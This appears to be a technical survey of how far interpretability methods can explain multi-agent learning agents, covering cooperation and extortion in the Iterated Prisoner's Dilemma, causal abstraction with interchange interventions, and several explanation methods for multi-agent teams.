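Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents get arbitrarily close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have a grain of truth and their models give every possible history nonzero probability. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own model, and each model correctly predicts what actually happens but can be wrong about anything else. For example, an agent that always cooperates never finds out what would have followed a defection, so it can hold a false belief about that forever.

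This allows outcomes that a Nash equilibrium rules out. Two copies can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if each believes the other will defect exactly when it does. Since neither defects, neither sees evidence against this belief.

The same freedom makes the concept weaker as an explanation. An agent might stick to a poor policy because it believes that any departure would bring disaster. Meulemans and colleagues show that, in any environment, any deterministic policy is the best response to some beliefs of this dogmatic kind. So saying that a trained agent "plays the best response to its beliefs" excludes no policy unless there is separate evidence of what those beliefs are. Dennett's example of explaining that a lectern stays where it is because it "wants" to has the same problem.

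### Predictive policy improvement

The agents of Weis and colleagues are a much smaller and entirely practical version of this idea. Their learning method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next observation, action and reward in a game, so the network predicts its own moves along with its partner's. When the agent has to move, it uses the network as a simulator. It plays out the next 15 rounds after each possible action and estimates the total reward $\hat{Q}$ that would follow. It then adjusts the network's prediction of its own action:

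$$\pi(a \mid x) \ \propto\ p(a \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\, \hat{Q}(x,a)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the history, $p$ is the network's probability that the agent takes action $a$, and $\beta$ controls how much the simulated rewards matter. Weis and colleagues set $\beta$ to a low value, 0.01. Suppose the simulations show 15 rounds of mutual cooperation if the agent cooperates and 15 rounds of mutual defection if it defects. Their payoffs for these outcomes are 1 and 0 per round, so the totals are 15 and 0, and the odds of cooperating rise by a factor of $e^{0.15}$, or about 1.16. If the network had given cooperation a probability of 50 per cent, the agent would now cooperate 54 per cent of the time.

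Planning therefore has little influence on any single move, but its effects add up over training. In each of 30 phases, the agents play 20,000 games, and a new network learns to predict these games along with all the earlier ones. The new network thus learns some of the slight preference that planning added, and predicts it even without planning. If every phase added the gain given above and the next network learned all of it, the odds of cooperating would grow about ninetyfold over 30 phases. The real growth should be slower, because the older games stay in the training data.

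This affects how much of a PPI agent's move anyone can explain. Printing the simulated games would show which replies the agent predicted from its partner, but in the example those games account for only four percentage points of the decision. The rest comes from $p$, which the network computes in a way that nobody has interpreted. Each phase also starts from random parameters, so even if researchers found a unit that tracked the partner in one phase's network, the next network might have no similar unit.

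Weis and colleagues connect these agents to the theory mathematically. Training stabilizes when the network is predicting the games that its own policy produces. They prove that if those predictions were perfect, the result would be consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof assumes that any action the agent never takes would be followed by the lowest possible reward forever. It therefore shows that some beliefs would justify the policy, but not that the network holds them. They also don't show that the trained networks predict perfectly.

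### Why training leads to cooperation

In the main experiment, the learning agents play games of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player whose five numbers are chosen at random. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has. Besides PPI, Weis and colleagues use advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and does no planning. They repeated the experiments with 10 random seeds, and the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under both methods.

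The A2C agents also cooperate, using a network similar to that of the PPI agents, but they do not predict their own actions and percepts or simulate future rounds. Self-prediction, the central idea of the framework, is therefore unnecessary for cooperation in this game, though it may still be how the PPI agents come to cooperate.

Two ablations test which training conditions matter. When Weis and colleagues removed the memory-one players, both methods produced mutual defection. For A2C, this is good evidence that the varied pool is a cause of the cooperation. The evidence is less clear for PPI because they also replaced the first network's usual training data, 200,000 games between random memory-one players, with random moves, and either change could have caused the defection.

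In the second ablation, each agent received a label describing its partner at the start of each game. The label gave a memory-one player's probabilities and was all zeros for a learning agent. Cooperation collapsed again. Weis and colleagues reasonably conclude that inferring the partner's strategy during the game is critical, but the label also let each agent keep one policy for learning agents and another for everyone else. Without the label, an agent that has learned to reciprocate with players resembling tit-for-tat may do the same with any learning agent that acts like one. Some of the cooperation could have spread this way, and both ablations would have given the same results if it had.

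Weis and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, which builds on earlier attempts to make agents take account of each other's learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how independently trained agents kept defecting in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents trained with LOLA, a 2018 method, surprised its designers by learning tit-for-tat. LOLA gives each agent an explicit model of how its opponent will update its policy. M-FOS, a 2022 successor, influenced opponents' learning without such a model. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, a 2025 paper that shares several authors with both Google papers, then suggested that awareness of another agent's learning leads to cooperation through extortion.

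### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012. With the payoffs that Weis and colleagues use, one such strategy cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0 after DD. Against a partner that always cooperates, it cooperates in five rounds out of seven on average and earns about 1.29 per round, while its partner earns about 0.43. If the partner always defects, both soon earn 0 per round. So a partner that looks for its best reply will cooperate, even though the extortioner earns three times as much, but a partner that defects whatever happens cannot be extorted.

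The ability to adapt makes an agent vulnerable. If an agent learns its partner's strategy during a game and plays the best reply, the partner can push it into cooperating on bad terms. If a second agent trains against it, reward will favour policies that do this.

Training can move two extortioners towards cooperation because, while both are still learning, each faces a partner that rewards it for cooperating more. If both instead play the fixed strategy above, they eventually defect in the same round, and neither ever cooperates again.

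Weis and colleagues tested this chain in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random memory-one players. Against fixed strategies, it moved to the best reply within the game. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to take the larger share of the reward. Finally, they trained two agents with such extortion policies against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and across training.

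For PPI, with 10 seeds at each stage, this is good evidence that every link in the chain can occur. It is weaker evidence that the chain produces cooperation in the mixed pool, where all the stages happen at once. For the mixed pool, Weis and colleagues rely on how agents play within a game early in training, before cooperation is established. Both kinds of learning agent seem to try extortion in the opening rounds and then cooperate more. This pattern fits their explanation and is harder to explain if reciprocity just spread from the memory-one players. However, they did not test whether blocking extortion in the mixed pool would make cooperation disappear.

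The evidence from A2C is less consistent. Weis and colleagues ran the staged tests with five seeds. In the last stage, the agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The A2C exploiter also received about 1.25 per round against its frozen partner, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI exploiter and 1 for mutual cooperation. The A2C exploiter's play was irregular enough that the researchers suspect "a complex adversarial strategy" instead of ordinary extortion. "Extortion" may therefore describe two rather different policies here, and nobody has looked inside either network to check.

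### How far the explanation reaches

The explanation of why training produced cooperation is fairly strong for this game, but it is unclear how far it extends. Weis and colleagues tested one game with one set of payoffs, and their fixed opponents were all memory-one players. Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, objects to drawing general conclusions from such settings because small changes, for example in the payoffs, the amount of noise or whether the players move at the same time, can each call for a different strategy. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise notes that the training population determines which opponents an agent learns to handle. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports a similar limit in a language model that did well against a simple strategy after training but lost to GPT-5.4. As of early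 December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the cooperation result.

Even the length of the games involves an assumption about the network. If both players know that round 100 is the last, each does best to defect in it. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for such small networks to behave as if the game had no end. That may well be right, but it implies that the networks do not make good use of the round number, and the researchers did not check whether the activations contain that number.

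PPI agents may also cooperate for a second reason. In the theory, identical agents cooperate because each takes its own choice as evidence about the other's. Weis and colleagues instead explain cooperation by each agent's ability to lower the other's payoff if it doesn't cooperate. Both reasons could apply to two PPI agents trained in the same way, because the agents are similar and each one's network predicts its own moves and its partner's together. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) outlines experiments that could separate the two reasons. Researchers can vary how similar an agent's partner is, how similar the agent takes it to be, or how much the agent stands to gain from cooperating, for instance by having it play once instead of repeatedly. If a PPI agent still cooperated with a similar partner when there were no later rounds, it could not be cooperating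 to avoid retaliation.

### Two ways to compute the same replies

None of this shows how a network works out what its partner is doing. Weis and colleagues call the ability "in-context co-player inference", and their evidence for it is that the agent's play improves during a game in a way that suits the particular partner. Their paper, including its appendices, reports no probes, ablation of units or other analysis of activations, so the inference is an interpretation of the agents' behaviour. In the agents that Kleiman-Weiner describes, inference about other players certainly takes place, because the designers wrote it into the program.

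At least two quite different computations would fit that behaviour. The agent from the first stage learned to play against random memory-one players. Its network might count how often the partner cooperated after each of the four joint outcomes, use the counts to estimate the partner's cooperation probabilities, and pick the strategy that does best against them. We could fairly say that this network infers its partner's strategy.

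Alternatively, the network might keep only two running averages of the reward it collects over the current round and the next, one for when it cooperates and one for when it defects. It would then favour the action with the higher average, without any model of its partner.

Suppose both networks choose at random for the first several rounds. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 1, but it makes the partner cooperate in the next round, which raises that round's reward by 2. The second network therefore learns that cooperating yields a net gain of 1, and it settles on cooperation. The first network does the same once its counts show that the partner copies its moves. Against a player that always defects or always cooperates, cooperating still lowers the current reward by 1 but brings no later gain, so both networks settle on defection. A graph of rewards over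 the course of the game would look much the same for the two networks.

Testing against more complicated opponents could distinguish these simple versions, because the best reply to some memory-one players depends on the last round's outcome, which two averages cannot capture. But a network could still match the curves by keeping separate averages for each of the four outcomes, or by adding special responses to particular opponents. Adding opponents would rule out some computations without showing which of the remaining ones the network uses.

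One could also separate the two by changing the network's input. PPI networks receive rewards as well as moves, so an experimenter could show one a game against tit-for-tat with false rewards that make cooperation look like the worse choice. A network that counts its partner's moves should keep cooperating, while one that averages its rewards should begin to defect. The result might still be ambiguous, because the network could be working out its rewards from the moves and ignoring the reward input. It could also behave erratically, because a history with false rewards is unlike anything in its training. In a more direct test, called an interchange intervention, the experimenter would copy the activations that supposedly hold the estimate of the partner from a game against a defector into a game against tit-for-tat, and see whether the agent starts to defect.

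## How can a high-level account be tested against the network?

Copying activations from one game into another tests an account only if the researcher has already worked out what should happen if the account is correct. To do this, the researcher has to write the account as a small program with named variables, decide which activations correspond to each variable, and calculate what the program would do if one variable had a different value. This procedure is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which applies the interventionist view of causes to neural networks. An experimenter can set any internal value in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

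### Matching an account to a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both the network and the account as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. The network may have thousands of variables, which are its activations, while the account may have only three or four.

An alignment connects the high-level account to the network. It assigns each variable in the account a group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and translates the values in that group into values of the variable. Any remaining activations go into a group that corresponds to no variable.

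Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the account and $\tau$ the translation. If $i$ is a change to the network, let $\omega(i)$ be the corresponding change to the account. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change $i$ that the alignment covers. In other words, changing the network, letting it run and translating the result should give the same answer as changing the account and running that.

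Setting activations to arbitrary values could put the network in a state it never enters on its own, so experimenters usually use values from real runs. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations in one group. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, the base, replacing that group's activations with the recorded ones. The experimenter makes the same swap in the account and compares its output with the network's.

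Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs agree. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the test only compares ordinary behaviour. Tests provide further information only when the two inputs differ.

### Two networks with the same policy

Suppose an agent's policy is to cooperate unless its partner defected in both of the last two rounds. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the partner's moves in the round before last and the last round, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The obvious account is that the agent remembers both moves and cooperates if at least one is 1.

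Two small networks, A and B, play this way. Each has two hidden units and cooperates when their values add up to at least 0.5. The values are $x_1$ and $x_2$ in network A, and $x_1$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ in network B.

| $x_1, x_2$ | A's hidden units | B's hidden units | Action of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | defect |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | cooperate |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | cooperate |
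| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | cooperate |

There are no other inputs, so the two networks always play the same way. To test the account, we match the first hidden unit to $x_1$ and the second to $x_2$, then replace one unit's value on a base input with its value on a source input. Four bases, four sources and two units give 32 tests. Network A passes all 32, and network B passes 28.

In one failure, the base is (1, 1) and $x_1$ is taken from the source (0, 1). The account now has $x_1 = 0$ from the source and $x_2 = 1$ from the base, so the agent should cooperate. In B, the base gives hidden values of 1 and 0, and the swap replaces the 1 with a 0. The sum is then 0, so B defects. When $x_1$ is 1, B's second unit is 0 whatever the partner did in the last round, so the hidden values don't record $x_2$.

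An interchange score means little without a baseline. Here the score is 28 out of 32, or 88 per cent, but a network that always cooperated would score 75 per cent, because the account predicts cooperation in 24 of the 32 tests.

No other alignment between the account's variables and B's units in this hidden layer would do better. B has the same hidden values after (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it must respond identically to the same swap in both cases. But if we replace $x_1$ with 0, the account predicts defection in one case and cooperation in the other. Counting all such conflicts shows that B must fail at least four tests under any alignment.

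A different account is accurate for B. B's second unit is 1 only when the partner has just returned to cooperation after defecting. B therefore cooperates if the partner cooperated in the round before last or has just returned to cooperation. B passes all 32 tests of this account, and A passes 28. Each account fits the inner workings of only one network, although both accounts fit the behaviour of both networks.

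The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted the agent to ignore the round before last. Setting the first unit to 0 makes A copy its partner's last move, but it makes B defect against a partner that has always cooperated.

### When no unit holds a variable

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own unit. Suppose network C has hidden units $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_2 - x_1$, and cooperates when $u$ is at least 0.5. It plays exactly like A and B. If we match each unit to one move, C passes only 24 of the 32 tests, whichever way we pair them. But both moves can be recovered from the units, since $x_1 = (u - v)/2$ and $x_2 = (u + v)/2$. If we convert the activations into these coordinates, make the swap there and convert back, C passes all 32 tests.

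This conversion is a 45-degree rotation with a change of scale. Each move corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the units' axes lie at an angle to these directions. In a real network nobody knows the angle, so researchers use a method called distributed alignment search to learn it.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions to give each variable. Each training example consists of a base, one or more sources, and the output that the algorithm would give after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce those outputs as often as possible. The final score is measured on examples that the search did not use.

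A standard test case is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural method is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to work this way and checked every swap that the alignment allows. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources.

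They also trained a network on the task. The algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights, but a learned rotation revealed it. This is a success for the method because psychologists had proposed the algorithm independently and nobody had designed the network to follow it.

### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation, and there is some reason to think that rotations are not always enough. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's size. The agents of Weis and colleagues are also recurrent and have to remember a sequence, so they may store information in a similar way.

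But allowing any invertible map makes the test far too easy. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that would produce it.
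- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The swaps in this theorem use only values that arise from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. Sutter and colleagues consider the theorem's conditions reasonable in practice. They prove that the second condition almost always holds for transformers with random initial parameters, if we ignore rounding.

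The theorem does not apply to network B because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden state. Suppose we add one unit that is 1 when the partner cooperated in both rounds and 0 otherwise, and that has no effect on the output. The four inputs now produce four different hidden states, so some invertible map translates each state into the two moves. If we swap $x_1$ in the translated version and convert back, B is in the state it would have reached on the mixed history, and it gives the right answer for that history. B therefore passes all 32 tests of an account that we know is false of it.

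The test no longer adds anything to the behavioural comparison, because the map takes $x_2$ from a unit that B never uses and puts it where it will affect the action.

Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. For a small network trained on hierarchical equality, the scores with rotations dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that this layer no longer represented the separate comparisons linearly. With flexible non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, and even an untrained network with random parameters scored over 80 per cent.

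They then tested language models from the Pythia family on completing a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned the task, and untrained models cannot do it either. Yet with non-linear maps, untrained models of every size scored 100 per cent, so a perfect score evidently does not require a network that can do the task.

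The researchers call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. With linear maps we may miss variables that the network uses, but with unrestricted maps we can "find" variables that it doesn't use, and there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Such maps can be hard to find in practice: an algorithm that copies the first object scored about 50 per cent with every type of map, and the researchers suspect that even their non-linear map was too small for it. Still, a high score from a powerful map is very weak evidence for an account.

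Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem when they argued that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if any mapping is allowed. Many thought that requiring the system to have the right causal structure would answer this argument. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the new theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument because it holds even when that requirement is met.

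### More than one perfect account

Other accounts may also pass the same tests equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively.

A search that started from the network's parts found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. It found 159 alignments with perfect interchange scores, including some for each algorithm.

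As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

These networks are tiny, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a large one. But the problem persisted in the one larger network the researchers tried, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that could perform the task. However, when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. An agent that plays many different games might therefore have fewer competing explanations than one that plays only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

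Méloux and colleagues rightly point out that someone who only needs to predict or control the network can use any account that works. But this doesn't help establish that an agent "infers its partner's strategy". If one perfect alignment described the network as estimating its partner's strategy and another described it as averaging its own rewards, the scores would give us no reason to prefer the first description. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

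### Restricting the map

The natural response to the theorem is to go back to linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. One of their results seems to support this. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned to complete the sentences about names, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most complex map's score was near perfect from the start. But they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

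More recent work suggests that linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can combine two directions that are unrelated in the network. Activations along one direction differ between two kinds of input, while moving along the other changes the output. Combining them makes it look as though the network uses the difference between the inputs to choose its output.

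For example, suppose an agent always cooperates. One of its activations is 1 if the partner is a reciprocator and −1 if it is a defector, but this activation affects nothing. A second activation is always 0.5, and the agent cooperates whenever it is positive. The agent's state is therefore (1, 0.5) with a reciprocator and (−1, 0.5) with a defector. Now suppose we take the reciprocator state as the base and replace only its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of the defector state, the source. This moves the state by (−1, −1), to (0, −0.5), and the agent defects. The swap makes it look as if the agent had been cooperating because it identified its partner as a reciprocator.

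In this example, a single game against a defector would expose the mistake. A mistake is harder to detect when the account also predicts ordinary behaviour correctly. Sutter and colleagues report such a case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that the model might have a variable for carrying the one. Searching with rotations failed to find this variable, but searching with a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded.

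The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map had found, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. It should have fallen much further if the model used those dimensions to carry the one. This does not quite prove that the model did not use them, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the geometry also suggests that it did not. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, and the answer changed along a perpendicular one. In a comparison case where the model did use the feature, the two directions were not perpendicular.

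Removing the dimensions takes little compute and would also expose the false account of the enlarged network B. The map cannot recover $x_2$ without the extra unit, but B plays exactly the same when that unit is removed. A swap can show that some activations can control an action, but showing that the network normally relies on them also requires removing them.

### Testing what the account leaves out

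An account also implies that the activations it ignores don't matter, which ordinary interchange tests do not check. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten systems whose correct explanations are known. One is a simulation of individual predators and prey, for which the correct explanation is a standard pair of equations for the two populations. Another is a transformer whose weights come from a known program. The researchers also deliberately broke the explanations to test which scores could detect the errors.

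Interchange accuracy detected subtle errors in only two of six experiments, while the researchers' own score, the causal abstraction error, detected them in all six. Computing this score involves changing several variables at once and also disturbing the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. About 30 interventions were enough in most of the systems.

The number of interventions needed to find an error grows in proportion to how rare the error is. For an error that shows up in one test out of a hundred, it takes about 300 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This is a concern for an agent whose account goes wrong only after an unusual sequence of moves.

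Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the new score does not solve the problem of contrived maps. In their benchmark, they knew the right alignment and built it by hand. With a trained agent, researchers must first find the alignment, and a sufficiently flexible search may find a contrived one that passes.

### Simpler maps and new inputs

Another reply is to prefer simple explanations. We need some preference of this kind because faithfulness alone does not favour useful accounts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that people and neural networks both tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, so a simple algorithm is more likely to be the one the network learned.

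However, the map's complexity has to count towards the total. A one-line account that needs an eight-layer neural network to connect it to the agent is not a simple explanation. There is no agreed way to weigh a more complicated map against a higher score. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a powerful classifier may learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Simplicity also doesn't always single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that it could not do so in small networks, and doubts that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

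Requiring the alignment to work on new inputs seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored poorly. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model tracks their order. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists for the inputs in question, not that anyone could learn it from a sample.

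Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a contrived map gives real control over the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. They mainly argue that a good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do in situations we have not yet observed. In one study they cite, researchers located the variables that a language model used for tasks such as checking whether a price lies between two numbers. This helped them predict whether the model would still be right when the task changed in an incidental way, such as from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

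They concede that if we only want to explain one fixed behaviour of one fixed system, it is hard to see what more we could want than a map that gives control. This seems too generous. The enlarged network B has one fixed behaviour and only four inputs, so we cannot expose a false account by testing it on new inputs. Yet the account is still wrong about which units B uses, and we can discover this by removing the extra unit.

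The agents of Weis and colleagues are better suited to this kind of test, because a game of 100 rounds has an enormous number of possible histories. A researcher could learn an alignment for "the estimate of the partner's strategy" from games against memory-one players, then test it in games against partners that remember several rounds. If the swaps still changed the agent's play as the account predicts, it would be hard to explain the result by saying that the alignment had memorised its training games. If they didn't, the alignment might be wrong, or the agent might have no such estimate for partners unlike those it trained with.

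## What do the explanation methods made for multi-agent learning deliver?

Some explanation methods for multi-agent learning describe what the agents do and leave the neural policy unchanged. Others replace all or part of the policy with something a person can read. Most of the methods do not involve swapping activations, and many do not use activations at all. Researchers have checked them in very different ways, and few of the checks concern how the network works.

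### Summaries of what a team did

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, design explanations for someone like the operator of a team of rescue robots, who wants to know which robots do which tasks and in what order. Each robot has its own policy and sees only the squares near it, so no robot's record contains the whole order of events. The same researchers' earlier method, in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), summarised a team's most probable course of action but assumed a single controller that could see everything.

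The new algorithm starts from each robot's list of finished tasks. Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire, robot 2 rescues a victim, and the two then clear a blocked road together. The algorithm creates a point for each task, labels it with the robots that did it, and draws an arrow from each task to the same robot's next task. It then deletes any arrow between two tasks that a longer path also connects. The resulting drawing, called a Hasse diagram, has arrows from the fire to the road and from the victim to the road, but none between the fire and the victim, because neither robot's list shows which came first.

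Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams are correct and complete. A diagram is correct if no path through it puts a robot's tasks in an order that contradicts that robot's record, and complete if each robot's full list of tasks appears along some path. Both properties relate the diagram to the record of one episode, not to the networks, so two teams that always behaved alike would get the same diagrams even if their networks worked quite differently.

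The diagrams are small. In the largest versions of four test environments, they averaged between 7 and 20 points, while the comparison graphs had between 265 and 1,274. The comparison somewhat favors the diagrams, because each diagram covers one episode and each graph covers 100. Boggess and colleagues suggest using the most frequent diagram to represent what the team is likely to do, but in a rescue scenario with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so none was more frequent than the others.

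The algorithm uses the same diagrams to answer three kinds of question. For "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?", it looks for the shortest logical condition that separates the moments when they completed C from all the others. A template turns the condition into a sentence, such as one saying that task A must be complete and that task B *may* need to be. "May" marks tasks whose order relative to C is unknown. For "Why don't they do C now?", the algorithm lists what is missing compared with the successful cases, and for "What do they do after C?", it lists the tasks that follow.

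"Must" is too strong a word here, because the answer only describes a regularity in the episodes. If the team always put out the fire first, the answer would include the fire even if the robots would have cleared the road just as readily if there had been no fire. Testing this would require an experiment without a fire. The answers can also be very vague. In the largest warehouse task, the agents worked so independently that the explanation listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

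Two user studies tested whether people could use the results. In the first, 20 people answered six questions such as "Must this task always come before that one?" They got an average of 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the comparison graphs. They rated the two almost the same, but found the new summaries slightly more complete. In the second, 21 people made better predictions with the new answers for all three kinds of question and rated them higher on all seven scales.

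This is good evidence that the method helps people learn what a team does, but the comparison methods were fairly easy to beat. No earlier method covered such teams, so Boggess and colleagues adapted single-agent methods. In the first study, participants had to work out from separate graphs how the agents cooperated.

### Strategies that can be run

In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) test an explanation by having agents follow it. They recorded 1,000 episodes of trained teams on each of four tasks. Their program groups similar episodes, averages the actions within short time intervals, keeps the actions that at least two agents share, and merges repeats.

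One task has four tanks fighting an enemy group in the video game StarCraft II. The program reduced the team's play to a timetable of about 30 steps:

| Steps | Action | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | west | move away from enemies |
| 4–6 | south and north | spread out |
| 7–9 | west | move away from enemies |
| 10–12 | east | advance |
| 13–30 | attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | concentrate fire |

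Tanks that followed the timetable won 93.2 per cent of their games, and the original networks won 93.7 per cent. The paper's abstract understates this result as 93 per cent of the original performance, although the two win rates are nearly equal. Wai and colleagues then altered the timetable. The win rate fell to 88.1 per cent when they changed one direction in the spreading step, to 69.9 per cent when they changed the second retreat, and to 19.8 per cent when they removed the spreading step.

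So the timetable works, and spreading out matters for winning, but it is much less clear that the timetable describes the networks. The timetable prescribes the same action at step 13 whatever has happened by then, while the networks receive a new observation at every step. A fixed timetable can do well here because the task varies little between episodes, and Wai and colleagues rate its randomness as low. They report no comparable win rates for the two tasks in which objects start in random places, where a fixed timetable should do much worse. The alterations changed only the timetable, so they show which moves win this game but not what the networks rely on.

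The third column of the table warrants particular caution. The program extracts only "west", because it never receives the enemies' positions, and "away from enemies" is a human interpretation. Explaining the tanks' reasons would require including the state of the game, which Wai and colleagues leave to future work.

Wai and colleagues also asked 31 people to watch ten recorded episodes, first without and then with explanations. Median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. Participants rated whether the explanation "contains accurate information", but they could compare it only with the video. Unlike Boggess and colleagues, they did not ask participants to predict anything.

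### How much each agent mattered

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide a team's result among its members. Suppose a team drawn from agents A, B and C earns 6 if it includes A and at least one of the others, and nothing otherwise. We let the agents join one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each adds to the team's earnings.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
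|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The averages are the Shapley values. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, with $v(S)$ the reward that the group $S$ would earn by itself, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

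The shares always add up to what the whole team earns, which makes them attractive for working out which agents contribute. But they don't show how the agents earned the reward. For example, the shares are 4, 1 and 1 whether A holds the key to a door that either of the others can push open, or A and one partner lift a box too heavy for one agent.

The shares also depend on how an agent's absence is simulated. An agent in a warehouse can't vanish, so the experimenter might make it stand still. Suppose B, when idle, blocks a doorway that C needs. A and C then earn nothing while B is idle, and the same calculation gives A, B and C shares of 3, 3 and 0. C now appears to contribute nothing, although no agent's policy has changed.

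The calculation also takes much more computation as the number of agents grows. Nine agents form 512 possible groups and 20 agents form more than a million, and estimating each group's reward takes many games. Poupart and colleagues suggest that tracing each agent's contribution backwards through the networks might take less computation, but they present this as an idea to explore.

### Which inputs mattered

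Saliency maps estimate how much each part of the input influenced a network's output, roughly as Shapley values estimate how much each agent contributed to the team's result. A typical map is a copy of the game screen with the more influential areas shown brighter. One way to make it is to blur each area in turn and measure how much the output changes. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025) apply a related idea to StarCraft teams. They used displays of the features that influenced an agent's recent decisions to identify patterns such as fleeing and several agents attacking the same target.

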